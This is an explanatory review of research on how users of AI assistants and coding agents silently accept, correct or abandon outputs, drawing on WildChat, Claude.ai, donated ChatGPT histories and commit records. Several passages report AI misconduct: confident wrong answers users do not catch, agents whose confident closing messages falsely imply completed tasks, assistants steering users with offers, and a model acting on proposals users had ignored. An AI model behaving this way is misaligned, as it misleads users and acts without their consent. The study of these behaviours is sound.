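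The walkaway was the most common type, and the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were also very common. Each of the three outnumbered all the visible failures. Only ten conversations were mystery failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is wrong by running the code.

It isn't always clear whether a failure was invisible. Potts and Sudhof use a real conversation to illustrate the confidence trap and the contradiction unravel. In it, a user asks which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT names Baltimore. It then says Baltimore had 348 homicides and, when the user asks about Chicago, that Chicago had 492. The user asks, "which city had the most homicides?" and ChatGPT answers Chicago, without mentioning its earlier answer. The user never complains, but asking nearly the same question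 again looks like a reaction to the conflicting numbers. The revised study's definitions list restating the original request as a sign of a visible failure.

### Most of the silence comes from people who wrote once

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent one message and got one reply. Potts and Sudhof call these conversations "single-turn" because they count only the user's messages. The user sent no later message that could mention a failure, so any failure in these conversations counts as invisible.

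Although Potts and Sudhof deny it, their figures imply that most invisible failures occurred in conversations where the user wrote only once. Visible and mixed failures add up to 13,189 conversations, nearly all of which must contain a follow-up message. Half of the failures in conversations with follow-ups were invisible, so those conversations contain about 13,200 invisible failures. The study found 49,368 invisible failures in total, which leaves about 36,000, or 73%, in conversations without a follow-up.

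The 79% figure therefore depends heavily on how many people ask one question and leave. The 50% figure for longer conversations is a better guide to how often users leave a failure unmentioned while they are still talking to the assistant. That is still a large share, if the judge is right about what counts as a failure.

The judge's labels are least reliable for walkaways. A walkaway is defined as a conversation where the user's goal is unmet and the user sends no further message. Every conversation ends with no further message, so the label depends on whether the judge rates the last reply as good enough. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on this label only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. Search companies had the same problem with abandoned queries.

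### Whether stronger models would fix these failures

An earlier version of the paper predicted that most of these failures would not disappear with more capable assistants. Opus 4.6 examined 1,038 failures and judged that 94% would probably or definitely persist with a much more capable assistant. It attributed 91% at least partly to how the assistant behaved in the exchange, rather than only to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common pattern, found in 79% of the failures, was that the assistant answered instead of asking for missing information.

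In one of these failures, a user asked for 75 words of directions for a teacher leading the first meeting of a school's professional learning community. The assistant wrote generic directions and exceeded the word limit, which was clearly a failure because the user had stated the limit. Opus 4.6 also faulted the assistant for not asking about the grade level and subject, but the user may have wanted general directions. Models often disagree about such cases. In the revised study, their kappa on whether an assistant had "generated without clarifying" was only 0.21.

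The revised paper replaces the prediction with an experiment. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same requests. The failure rate fell by more than three quarters, from 41.7% to under 10%. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that 94% of failures would persist, although that prediction also covered longer conversations. Some of the drop may come from the grading, since Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of similarly capable models. The starting rate of 41.7% is also puzzling, because the main study's figures imply that about 57% of conversations with one user message failed.

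Potts and Sudhof still expect the failure types to persist, because the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap remained the most common in the new answers. They also stress that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but the experiment contained no follow-up messages, so it could hardly have found anything else.

### Skilled users and the failures they notice

Some users may be better than others at catching failures. In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 1,000 English conversations a month over 27 months from a larger release of WildChat that runs to mid-2025. They excluded thousands of conversations built on one viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney and a stream of messages that apparently came from a bot in a gaming chat, which left 20,969 conversations.

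Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's skill with AI, or "fluency", as high, moderate, low or minimal. It looked for 17 behaviors that suggest skill, such as refining a result over several messages, and 7 that suggest a lack of it, such as passive acceptance. The scheme draws on Anthropic's AI Fluency Index. The failure labels came from the same two-stage procedure as before.

| | High fluency | Minimal fluency |
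| --- | --- | --- |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |

Skilled users thus met more failures and reacted to far more of them. If the remaining failures, which are mixed cases, are included, about 26% of the high-fluency conversations contained something the user let pass, compared with 21% of the minimal-fluency ones. However, skilled users had harder tasks and therefore more problems to notice.

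The scoring also partly creates the link between skill and visible failure, because a message that pushes back against a bad answer both raises the user's fluency rating and makes the failure visible. A user who gets a good answer at once and leaves can look passive. Sonnet 4.5 rated conversations rather than people, so the same person could be rated highly fluent when debugging a program and minimally fluent when asking for a synonym.

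The higher failure rate doesn't mean that skilled users end up with worse results. A conversation counts as a failure if something goes wrong at any point, so the hydrologist's original conversation would probably count, even though it ends in "Perfect, thanks". When Potts and Sudhof used a statistical model to hold task complexity, conversation length and some other factors constant, each step up the fluency scale raised the odds of a failure-free conversation by about 12%. One of those factors was the number of skilled behaviors, so it's hard to say what the fluency rating still measured.

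There is less evidence on recovery. High-fluency conversations had the strongest association with partial recovery, which leaves some of the original goal unmet. The study doesn't give a recovery rate for any group or count the failures that users got completely fixed.

### What users said about their own conversations

Users' own accounts can be used to check the judges. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 students, who rated their satisfaction and noted their purpose and how each conversation went. By the students' accounts, 23% of the conversations failed, although the average rating was 4.19 out of 5. The researchers could recognize most of these failures only by reading the notes alongside the conversations. One student sent 16 follow-up messages in a conversation that looked productive. The student rated it 4 but noted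 that about 10% of the content was inaccurate.

Some users do give up after a failure without mentioning it. One student wrote, "I felt like it was too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped." But only 12% of the conversations without a follow-up message failed, compared with 30% of those with one, so a student who left after the first answer had usually got the help they wanted. These rates may not hold for WildChat, because the students chose which conversations to submit and probably used better models. Users also can't report errors they haven't noticed, which a capable judge is more likely to catch.

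A follow-up message doesn't reliably show what the user thought either. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. It tested whether software could pick out the messages that came right after those replies, which made up 17.8% of the total. On a measure where guessing scores 17.8%, the best detectors reached about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given the user's message alone and about 20% when also given the assistant's reply. In one case, a user moved on from an explanation of a search function to the next piece of code, and GPT-5.1 wrongly classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction.

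Another user marked a draft Instagram bio as dissatisfying and replied only "SHORTER", which would be ambiguous in a public log. The dataset is small, and the detectors received at most one earlier message, while the judges in the WildChat studies had tags from the whole conversation.

Model judges can also miss failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested them on simulated customer-service tasks where a database recorded the true outcome. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, because they treated an agent's confident closing message as proof that it had done the job.

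### How much a lack of complaints proves

Two versions of a study of invisible failures in WildChat give very different estimates of how often a conversation without complaints contains a failure. In the revised version, the judge found a failure in 57% of the 86,811 conversations with no visible reaction to one. The earlier version used Sonnet 4.5 to label 168,563 WildChat conversations, with instructions to skip doubtful signals. The same calculation on those labels gives 14%.

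Even the lower figure is too high to treat implicit acceptance as proof of success. The errors are also unlikely to be random. A user who believes a confident wrong answer has no reason to object, so counting every conversation without complaints as a success would reward some of the most misleading replies. Treating silence as failure would be no better, since it would penalize answers that gave users everything they needed.

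## Provider data and donated histories: friction, recovery and offered next steps

Companies that run assistants have fuller records of ordinary use than public chat logs provide, but publishing those records would expose their customers. Researchers have recently found two ways to study them. Anthropic let three outside groups query its data without reading any conversations, and a team from India, Germany and the Netherlands paid ChatGPT users to request their own chat histories and donate them.

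Shao, Zhao and colleagues (*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations that Anthropic drew at random from its Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The Stanford University team wanted to know what work people bring to Claude, who directs it and where it goes wrong. The sample covers free and paid personal accounts but excludes business accounts and the coding agent Claude Code, which another group in the pilot is studying.

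### Counting conversations that the researchers can't read

Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, has Claude read each conversation and answer a fixed list of questions that the researchers wrote. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, Claude completes a sentence such as "When faced with friction, the user responds by", software groups similar sentences into clusters, and Claude names and describes each cluster. Shao and colleagues received only these descriptions, the size of each cluster and tables of how the labels overlap.

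They therefore couldn't check any label against the Claude conversation it came from. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, with ten conversations per question. At first, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until agreement reached 100% on the same conversations, so the final score shows only that the wording works for those conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, because a labeller that is right 74% of the time would get one about once in twenty tries. In a further test on 10,000 WildChat conversations, the labels varied between conversations, but random labels would too.

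Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its account of the pilot that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against treating cluster sizes as precise measures of how common a behavior is. A second run on the same data would produce different clusters, and Claude tends to name a problem, however minor, when asked to look for one. The study's percentages are therefore rough, even though they are reported with decimal places. Anthropic paid for the runs and could review the write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that would help people misuse Claude, but it had no other say over the findings.

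### Vague requests and longer conversations

Claude rated how precisely each user wrote, from 1 (vague goals with little detail) to 6 (exact wording with explicit criteria for success). The most common rating was 2, and the average was 2.74. In 41% of conversations, the user asked for the whole result at once instead of breaking the work into steps. The precision ratings are consistent with the idea that people start with a short, rough request and then fix the result, but they cover all of a user's messages, not just the first.

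Conversations were longer when more was at stake. Claude sorted tasks into four tiers, from "ephemeral" (private and easy to undo) to "high-stakes" (irreversible or with major public, financial or legal effects). The average conversation had 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest. Shao and colleagues don't say whether they count a message and its reply as one turn or two. A third of the conversations had no task to rate. Of the rest, 56% fell into the top two tiers, which is about 37% of all conversations, though Anthropic's summary says "over half".

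Conversations nearly doubled in length between the lowest and the highest tier, but users revealed their context only slightly more gradually. The rating for this, which runs from 1 (all context in the first message) to 6 (context revealed slowly over many turns), rose by only 8%, or less than half a point. This gives little support to the idea that conversations about important tasks run longer because users keep remembering requirements they left out. The extra turns may have gone to harder problems or closer checking.

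Claude also classified what users did with the output. The most common label in every tier was "adapt", for users who reworked the output significantly or refined it in further messages. Its share ranged from 46% in the lowest tier to 60% in the second-highest. The share labeled "direct use", for users who took the output as it was, fell from 21% in the lowest tier to 13% in the highest.

Neither label records what happened outside the chat. In one of the paper's examples from WildChat, a user asks for a story, gets it and writes nothing more. The label is "direct use", but the judge in Potts and Sudhof's study could have called the same ending a walkaway. In another example, a user asks for a comic video script in which "the NK" answers the web's most common questions. ChatGPT writes about North Korea, and the user replies, "NK as in Night King", meaning the villain from *Game of Thrones*.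 The label is "adapt", although the user was correcting a misunderstanding. Some of the "adapting" in the Claude data is therefore probably users trying to get what they had wanted from the start.

In the highest tier, users reworked the output less than in the tier below and asked for explanations more (21%, up from 11%). Shao and colleagues first describe this as close scrutiny before users rely on the output and later warn that it could weaken human oversight, and the label is compatible with both interpretations.

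### Where friction comes from

Claude found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. The question it answered lists "clarification loops" as friction, along with misunderstandings, incorrect outputs and failed attempts, so an assistant can add to the count by asking a sensible question.

How far the true rate lies from 49.7% depends on two error rates that the study didn't measure. If Claude notices a share *h* of the conversations that contain friction, and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't, then

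true rate = (0.497 − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

With *h* at 90% and *f* at 20%, the true rate is 42%. With *h* at 70% and *f* at 5%, it is 69%.

Claude traced the friction to the user alone in 19.4% of these conversations, almost always because the request left something out. It traced it to the assistant alone in 38.6%, mostly because the assistant lacked an ability (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%). In the largest group, 42.0%, the user left something out and the assistant misread the request, and the two problems compounded each other.

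Underspecification played some part in 61% of the conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations, if we count both the cases where the user alone left something out (18.8%) and the mixed ones. This figure is the study's most direct evidence on unstated goals, but it may well be too high. Claude read each conversation to the end before judging the request, and a request easily looks incomplete to a reader who knows what the user asked for later. Claude was also judging its own conversations, and may have been too ready to share the blame with users. The instructions for naming the clusters gave "User underspecification", "AI hallucination", "Mutual misalignment" and "AI capability limit" as examples, and the results fall into much the same categories.

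Even if the 42.0% were exact, it wouldn't separate details a careful reader could have inferred from those the assistant had to ask about. For example, the request for a script about "the NK" gave almost no clue that the user meant the Night King, so asking was the only reliable way to avoid writing the wrong script.

Claude also judged whether the friction was "productive", meaning it led to clarification, refinement, deeper understanding or better output. The friction in the Night King conversation counts as productive because the second script was about the right character. But productive friction can still waste time, since a single question might have saved the user from reading the first script.

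Topics with frequent and mostly productive friction, such as software debugging, embedded hardware and brand identity, made up 33.0% of topics but accounted for 40.8% of consequential or high-stakes tasks. Shao and colleagues conclude that productive friction is concentrated in important work, but these two numbers don't show that, because topics differ in size. If these topics are larger than average, they would contain a larger share of every kind of task.

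### Repairing, rewording and challenging

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. They made a repair in 49.7%, reformulated in 22.3%, and restarted within the same chat in 0.8%. Using the scheme of Shaikh and colleagues, the team assigned these categories by hand to cluster descriptions rather than to the conversations themselves.

"Repair" here covers more than direct corrections. For example, it includes users pasting in a text that Claude couldn't open. "Active" is also broad, and includes users trying to push Claude past a refusal with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. The data can't show when users gave up on a chat and started over in a new one.

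Some user responses had much better outcomes than others. The friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged Claude's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. The figure was 67.1% where users probed for a misunderstanding, for instance with a clarifying question, and 61.8% for repairs as a whole.

Users who only changed their wording did worse. Their friction was unproductive in 19.8% of conversations, and in 40.4% when they reworded a request after removing an image. The size of the gap between challenging and rewording can't be calculated from the 81.5% and the 19.8% alone, because they measure different things and a separate "mixed" label covered partial progress.

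They also do not show that challenging Claude causes success. Users who can challenge a piece of reasoning have usually spotted what is wrong with it, and that knowledge also helps them in the rest of the conversation, whereas users who reword a request may know only that the answer is bad.

The problems differ too. Suppose slips in reasoning get resolved 90% of the time and missing abilities 30% of the time, whatever the user does. If 86% of the users who challenge Claude are dealing with a slip, about 82% of them will succeed. If only half of the users who reword are dealing with one, 60% will succeed. In this example, users who reword would gain nothing by challenging Claude instead. Arguing won't help, for instance, if Claude can't process an image.

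The labelling may widen the gap because each conversation received only one description of the user's response and one verdict on the friction. If a user rewords a request twice, then challenges the answer and gets a better one, Claude may well describe the challenge and leave out the failed rewordings. Claude also produced both labels from the same text. A challenge usually brings an explanation, which can look like "deeper understanding" even if the answer was no better.

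In one of the paper's WildChat examples, ChatGPT guesses that a song used an ARP Odyssey synthesizer, and the user objects that it sounded more like a Minimoog. ChatGPT replies that the user may be right, but offers no evidence either way. The paper labels this friction unproductive. To test whether challenging a faulty reply works, researchers would have to give users the same reply and randomly assign them to challenge it or reword their request.

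### Leaving the fix to the assistant

In the remaining 21.3% of conversations with friction, users were passive, either dropping the subject or leaving the problem to Claude. Users in one cluster left the recovery to Claude by writing terse commands or vague complaints, sending a prompt again in the hope of a better result, or choosing "no preference" instead of giving guidance.

The hydrologist's "Still too busy" would fit this cluster. Shao and colleagues classify such responses as "advancing", meaning that the user acknowledges the reply and moves forward. Under Shaikh and colleagues' original definitions, her complaint would be a repair.

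A vague complaint can be a reasonable way to divide the work. The hydrologist can see in a second that the chart is cluttered, while finding the cause would take her longer. But the assistant then has to guess which element bothers her, which is how she lost two stations. Some users who say they have no preference may mean it, and then there is no unstated goal to find.

Claude rated the tone of more than four-fifths of all users as blunt, meaning that they made terse requests with no softening and didn't acknowledge the replies. It rated only 5.6% as polite and 0.9% as rude. If most users are blunt whether or not anything has gone wrong, a blunt message is weak evidence of annoyance.

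In early results from the University of Oxford's part of the pilot, as summarized by Anthropic, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, to engage intellectually when it was eccentric, and to seem satisfied when it simply helped. The results don't show whether Claude influenced the users or the users influenced Claude, and the original paper on Anthropic's tool didn't validate the tool's judgements of users' emotions.

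### Asking for changes without asking questions

Users can revise an assistant's work many times without questioning it. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 marked whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviors that the company considers signs of skill with AI.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work, which the index calls iteration. The sample contained only conversations with several exchanges, so this isn't the rate for all conversations. Conversations with iteration averaged 2.67 other skilled behaviors, compared with 1.33 in the rest. They were 5.6 times as likely to include a question about Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to include a remark that context was missing. Longer conversations give users more chances to do all of these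 things, and Anthropic notes that the links are only correlations.

The pattern changed in the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced an artifact, such as an app, a document or a piece of code. The table shows how much more or less common some behaviors were in these conversations than in those without an artifact.

| User's behavior | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Clarifies the goal | +14.7 |
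| Specifies a format | +14.5 |
| Gives examples | +13.4 |
| Iterates | +9.7 |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checks facts | −3.7 |
| Points out missing context | −5.2 |

One explanation is that users assume work is finished when it looks finished, but the index didn't measure how polished anything looked. Anthropic offers two alternatives. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and users may test the result elsewhere, such as by running the code. Users who state their goal and format may also leave less context for Claude to miss, in which case the 5.2-point drop would be good news.

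Shao and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Claude did the work with little or no user input beyond the request in 58.7% of conversations about creating presentation slides, compared with 4.2% of those about fixing consumer hardware. Someone whose printer still doesn't print knows the advice has failed, but problems with a slide may go unnoticed until someone presents it.

The hydrologist's conversation would count as iteration. She asks for repeated changes, but never asks why the assistant chose its font size or whether it needs to know where she will show the chart. Either question might have led her to mention the lecture hall.

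### When the assistant proposes the next step

Assistants also try to direct the conversation by ending a reply with a question or an offer. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often users go along with this. They recruited 300 people, each with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations over at least 90 days. The participants used the right of access in European data protection law to obtain their histories, then donated them for a few dollars.

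The collection contains about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants wrote most of them before they could have known about the study, so it can hardly have influenced what they said. However, people with embarrassing histories may have declined to take part. The donated conversations average 6.0 turns (the study counts a user's message and ChatGPT's reply as one turn), compared with 2.6 for WildChat's most active users.

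GPT-4o labeled each reply after reading it along with the user's next message. ChatGPT proposed no direction in 57.1% of turns. Users followed its proposal in 18.3% of turns and didn't in 24.6%, so they took up about 43% of its proposals. These numbers are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels were right only 75% of the time in a check on 50 conversations.

Proposals became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the share of conversations in which users followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations with such proposals grew longer, and they suggest that successful steering by the assistant leads to deeper exchanges. But the reverse is at least as likely, because a longer conversation gives the assistant more chances to make a proposal that the user follows. If users follow a proposal in 5% of turns, the chance that they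 follow at least one is 10% in a two-turn conversation and 26% in a six-turn conversation.

The study's definition of following a proposal also combines two different events: answering a question and accepting an offer. If ChatGPT asks which city a user lives in and the user answers, the study counts that as successful steering, just as it does when the user accepts an offer to plan a trip. The question may help ChatGPT do what the user already wanted, while the offer introduces a new task. Counting both may also help explain why users disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations where they followed a proposal but in only about 40% of those where they rejected or ignored one, since answering a question often means revealing something.

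Users followed at least one proposal in 42.3% of conversations when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, 34.4% when they used it as an assistant and 25.3% when they sought advice. People who ask for advice may need nothing more once they have read the answer.

Offers make acceptance harder to interpret. Suppose the assistant answers the hydrologist's "Perfect, thanks" by offering to add a trend line, and she writes "yes". She may have wanted a trend line all along, she may like the idea now that she has heard it, or she may agree because "yes" is the easiest thing to type. In the last two cases, she has approved a goal that came from the assistant rather than one she already had.

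In a log, her "yes" looks like a task extension, which Shaikh and colleagues treat as a sign that a conversation is going well. An assistant could therefore produce more of these signs by ending every reply with an offer, without getting better at the user's original task. But a researcher can check the log to see whether the user or the assistant first mentioned the trend line.

Offers that users ignore can cause trouble later if the assistant remembers them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 160 artificial scenarios in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the history and moves on without comment in another. When a new pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask in the second.

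The team tried four models, each with several kinds of memory, and no combination handled both versions correctly in more than 23% of cases. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the models got at most 14% right when given the full history. An error isn't necessarily an unauthorized action, since an assistant that always asks would also score zero. But Alibaba's Qwen model, with one of the memory systems, acted on 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. That rose to 53% when the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to the model's input.

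Adding a note of whether the user had accepted each proposal helped two of the three models. The share of scenarios handled correctly in both versions rose from 9% to 34% for Qwen and from 7% to 41% for DeepSeek, but stayed near zero for Google's Gemini. All three were light, fast models, so the strongest current models may do better.

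## Coding sessions: acceptance that can be checked in the code

Programming leaves more evidence of what users do with an assistant's work than a chat about a cover letter, where the record ends when the user takes the letter without comment. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an assistant that can open and edit a project's files and run commands. Its session log records those actions, test results and any point where the user interrupted it. Most programmers also use Git, which stores a snapshot of the project, called a *commit*, whenever they choose to save a set of changes. By comparing the log with the commits, a researcher can check whether a user kept the work they had silently accepted.

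Chat logs about code don't show whether users kept the code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, therefore had to judge satisfaction from the messages in a sample of 378 programming conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and users turned to correcting errors.

### Linking messages to commits

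*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) joined the two records for almost 18,000 sessions, collected from 707 public code repositories between January and September 2026. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session alongside the project and works out which committed lines came from the agent. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

These 589 users are early adopters who work in public. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and the collection includes no company code. It also misses many of the worst failures, because a session log enters the repository only with a commit, and someone who throws away all of the agent's work usually leaves no log. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a zero, the true average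 would be 58.6.

### Corrections, failure reports and interruptions

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. A turn here is a user's message plus everything the agent does before it stops. Pushback includes corrections, rejections such as "undo that", and reports that something doesn't work. Users who left all the code to the agent pushed back about as often as those who wrote code themselves.

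The definition is stricter than some used on chat logs. "Change the button color to blue" counts as ordinary progress, and so would the hydrologist's request for bigger labels. But "actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction, even if the agent did exactly what the user asked and the user then had a better idea.

A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, assigned these labels. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, it correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. If it was equally accurate on the rest, the true pushback rate could range from 25%, if every mistake was a false alarm, to 67%, if every mistake was a miss. If it had the same error rate on pushback and other messages, the true rate would be 43%.

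Few of these users changed their overall goal. GPT-5.4 labeled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. This suggests that most late corrections concern details, but it doesn't show that users had those details in mind from the start, because someone who discovers a preference on seeing the result also counts as a nitpicker. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels in only 69% of test cases.

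Users often interrupt Claude without objecting to its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 14%, users had received enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in another 5% they were changing their requirements.

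Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had done around ten sessions. They were also about twice as likely to let Claude act without asking permission for each step. New users can object by refusing permission, so their lower interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean they were happier with the work.

Some users interrupt before the agent has written any code. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interruptions came just as the agent moved from planning to execution, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions. A plan lets the user respond while changing course still takes little work.

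In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found in its own data that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted. Part of the difference may be that SWE-chat appears to count only uses of a special question tool, so it would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply.

### How much of the agent's code users keep

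To trace the code, Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agent had made, marked each new line as the agent's, and looked for those lines in the commit. They could do this for the 47.7% of sessions that matched particular commits unambiguously. They calculated two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when it finished

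The second leaves out lines that the agent replaced itself. Overall, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. In the study, a session is "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and "collaborative" if it wrote some but less than that. The table shows what happened to all the lines the agents wrote. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others.

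| Sessions | Committed | Replaced by the agent | Deleted by the user | Rewritten by the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 9.3% | 31.7% | 3.1% |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 6.2% | 26.7% | 2.1% |
| Both | 59.4% | 8.1% | 29.8% | 2.7% |

Users therefore dropped about ten times as many lines as they rewrote. Dropping code can be a silent rejection, but a programmer may also delete a temporary test that is no longer needed, or cut a feature after a change of plan. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. So the software usually identified deletions correctly, but the check doesn't show why users dropped the code.

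The table also leaves out a third kind of session, "human-only", in which none of the committed code came from the agent. These make up a quarter of the dataset. In many of them the agent probably just explained code or handled Git, but a session in which the agent wrote 500 lines and the user rejected them all would also count as human-only. Complete rejections can therefore be missing from the survival figures even when the session was recorded.

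Vibe coders kept more of the agent's code, which might mean that the agent served them better or that they looked less closely. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. If a user replaces one of the agent's functions with a handwritten one, less of the agent's code survives and the session also counts as "collaborative".

Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the dataset's first release in April to 59.4%. The dataset has also more than tripled in size since then and added many more projects and agents, so the rise is poor evidence that any one agent improved.

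### A silent rewrite in three records

Suppose the hydrologist wants a program that redraws her chart whenever new readings arrive. A coding agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with better ones, so it has written 120 lines in total, of which 100 remain. She accepts the change without comment and closes the session. Later she rewrites 50 of the remaining lines in her own editor and commits the program.

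The transcript contains a request, plausible work and no complaint. From the transcript, a judge would probably call the session a success, or perhaps a walkaway, depending on how it assessed the code. In the commit record, the session has a survival rate of 50% and a coding efficiency of 42%, and it falls in the collaborative group. The user's rating would depend on when she gave it. She might give five stars before she starts editing and three afterwards, or five both times because the agent saved her an afternoon.

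The 50% doesn't measure how wrong the agent was, because software that compares files line by line treats a line as changed if a single character differs. Renaming a variable on 50 lines affects the rate as much as fixing 50 lines with faulty calculations. Someone has to read the edits to judge how serious the agent's mistakes were.

Her edits can also reveal preferences she never stated, which is why some researchers train models on user edits. If she renamed the variables to match her other programs, the agent could have found the convention in her files. If she changed how the program treats missing readings, the agent may have needed to ask. If she removed the legend because she disliked it once she saw it, asking at the start might not have helped. A coding agent has far more material than a chatbot for inferring unstated preferences, since the existing project already reflects many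 of them.

### Who makes the decisions

Users leave most of the small choices to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

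In much of that 80%, users implicitly accepted many choices at once, as with the hydrologist's first chart. The study can't distinguish choices users were glad to delegate from ones they would have made differently.

People who knew more about the task got more work from each instruction. A typical novice's message led to five actions and about 600 words of output, while an expert's led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. But experts also bring different tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and a few other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, far less than the difference before adjustment.

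The model rated expertise partly by how precisely users worded their instructions. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from their more precise requests, which leave the agent less to guess. A novice who wrote a good specification might get the same benefit.

### What counted as success

Anthropic couldn't ask users whether they had got what they wanted, so it used two measures. For "judged success", a model read the transcript and assessed whether the user had achieved their aim. "Verified success" also required at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user saying that it was right. Between 28 and 33% of sessions by people with intermediate or greater expertise reached verified success, compared with 15% for novices. The model judged 91 to 92% of the more expert group's sessions to be at least partly successful, compared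 with 77% for novices.

The gap between those figures shows how often sessions are judged successful from the conversation alone. Even the stricter measure covers only what happens during the session. The hydrologist committed her program from her own editor, so her session might not count as verified. If the agent had made the commit, the session would probably count, and her later rewriting would not change that. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether people later used the code or discarded it. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest verified rate of any large occupational group. The company suggests that they may direct an agent well, or may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied.

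The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. This doesn't show that Claude's code needed less repair, because the broken code wasn't necessarily Claude's and other uses were growing. Writing and data analysis doubled their share, from about 10% to 20%. If the number of fixing sessions had stayed the same while all other sessions roughly doubled, the share of fixing sessions would have fallen by about this much.

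### Faults in code and answers that users approved

Code can survive because nobody examined it. Baumann and colleagues checked each commit with a program that searches for known security weaknesses. Vibe-coded sessions had the higher survival rate, but their commits introduced 0.47 potential weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones.

The size of that difference is doubtful. A third of the findings were about one setting in files that automate tasks on GitHub. The rate for all commits was 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contained only a few percent of the lines. Very large human commits, perhaps full of data or generated files, may have made human code look safer per line than it is.

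In a controlled study, programmers approved of an agent's answers that experts considered wrong. For *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) hired 49 programmers to examine a medical-records program with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and kept 34 of the dialogues. The programmers judged how well the program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Such requirements are hard to test because they are vague and concern the whole system.

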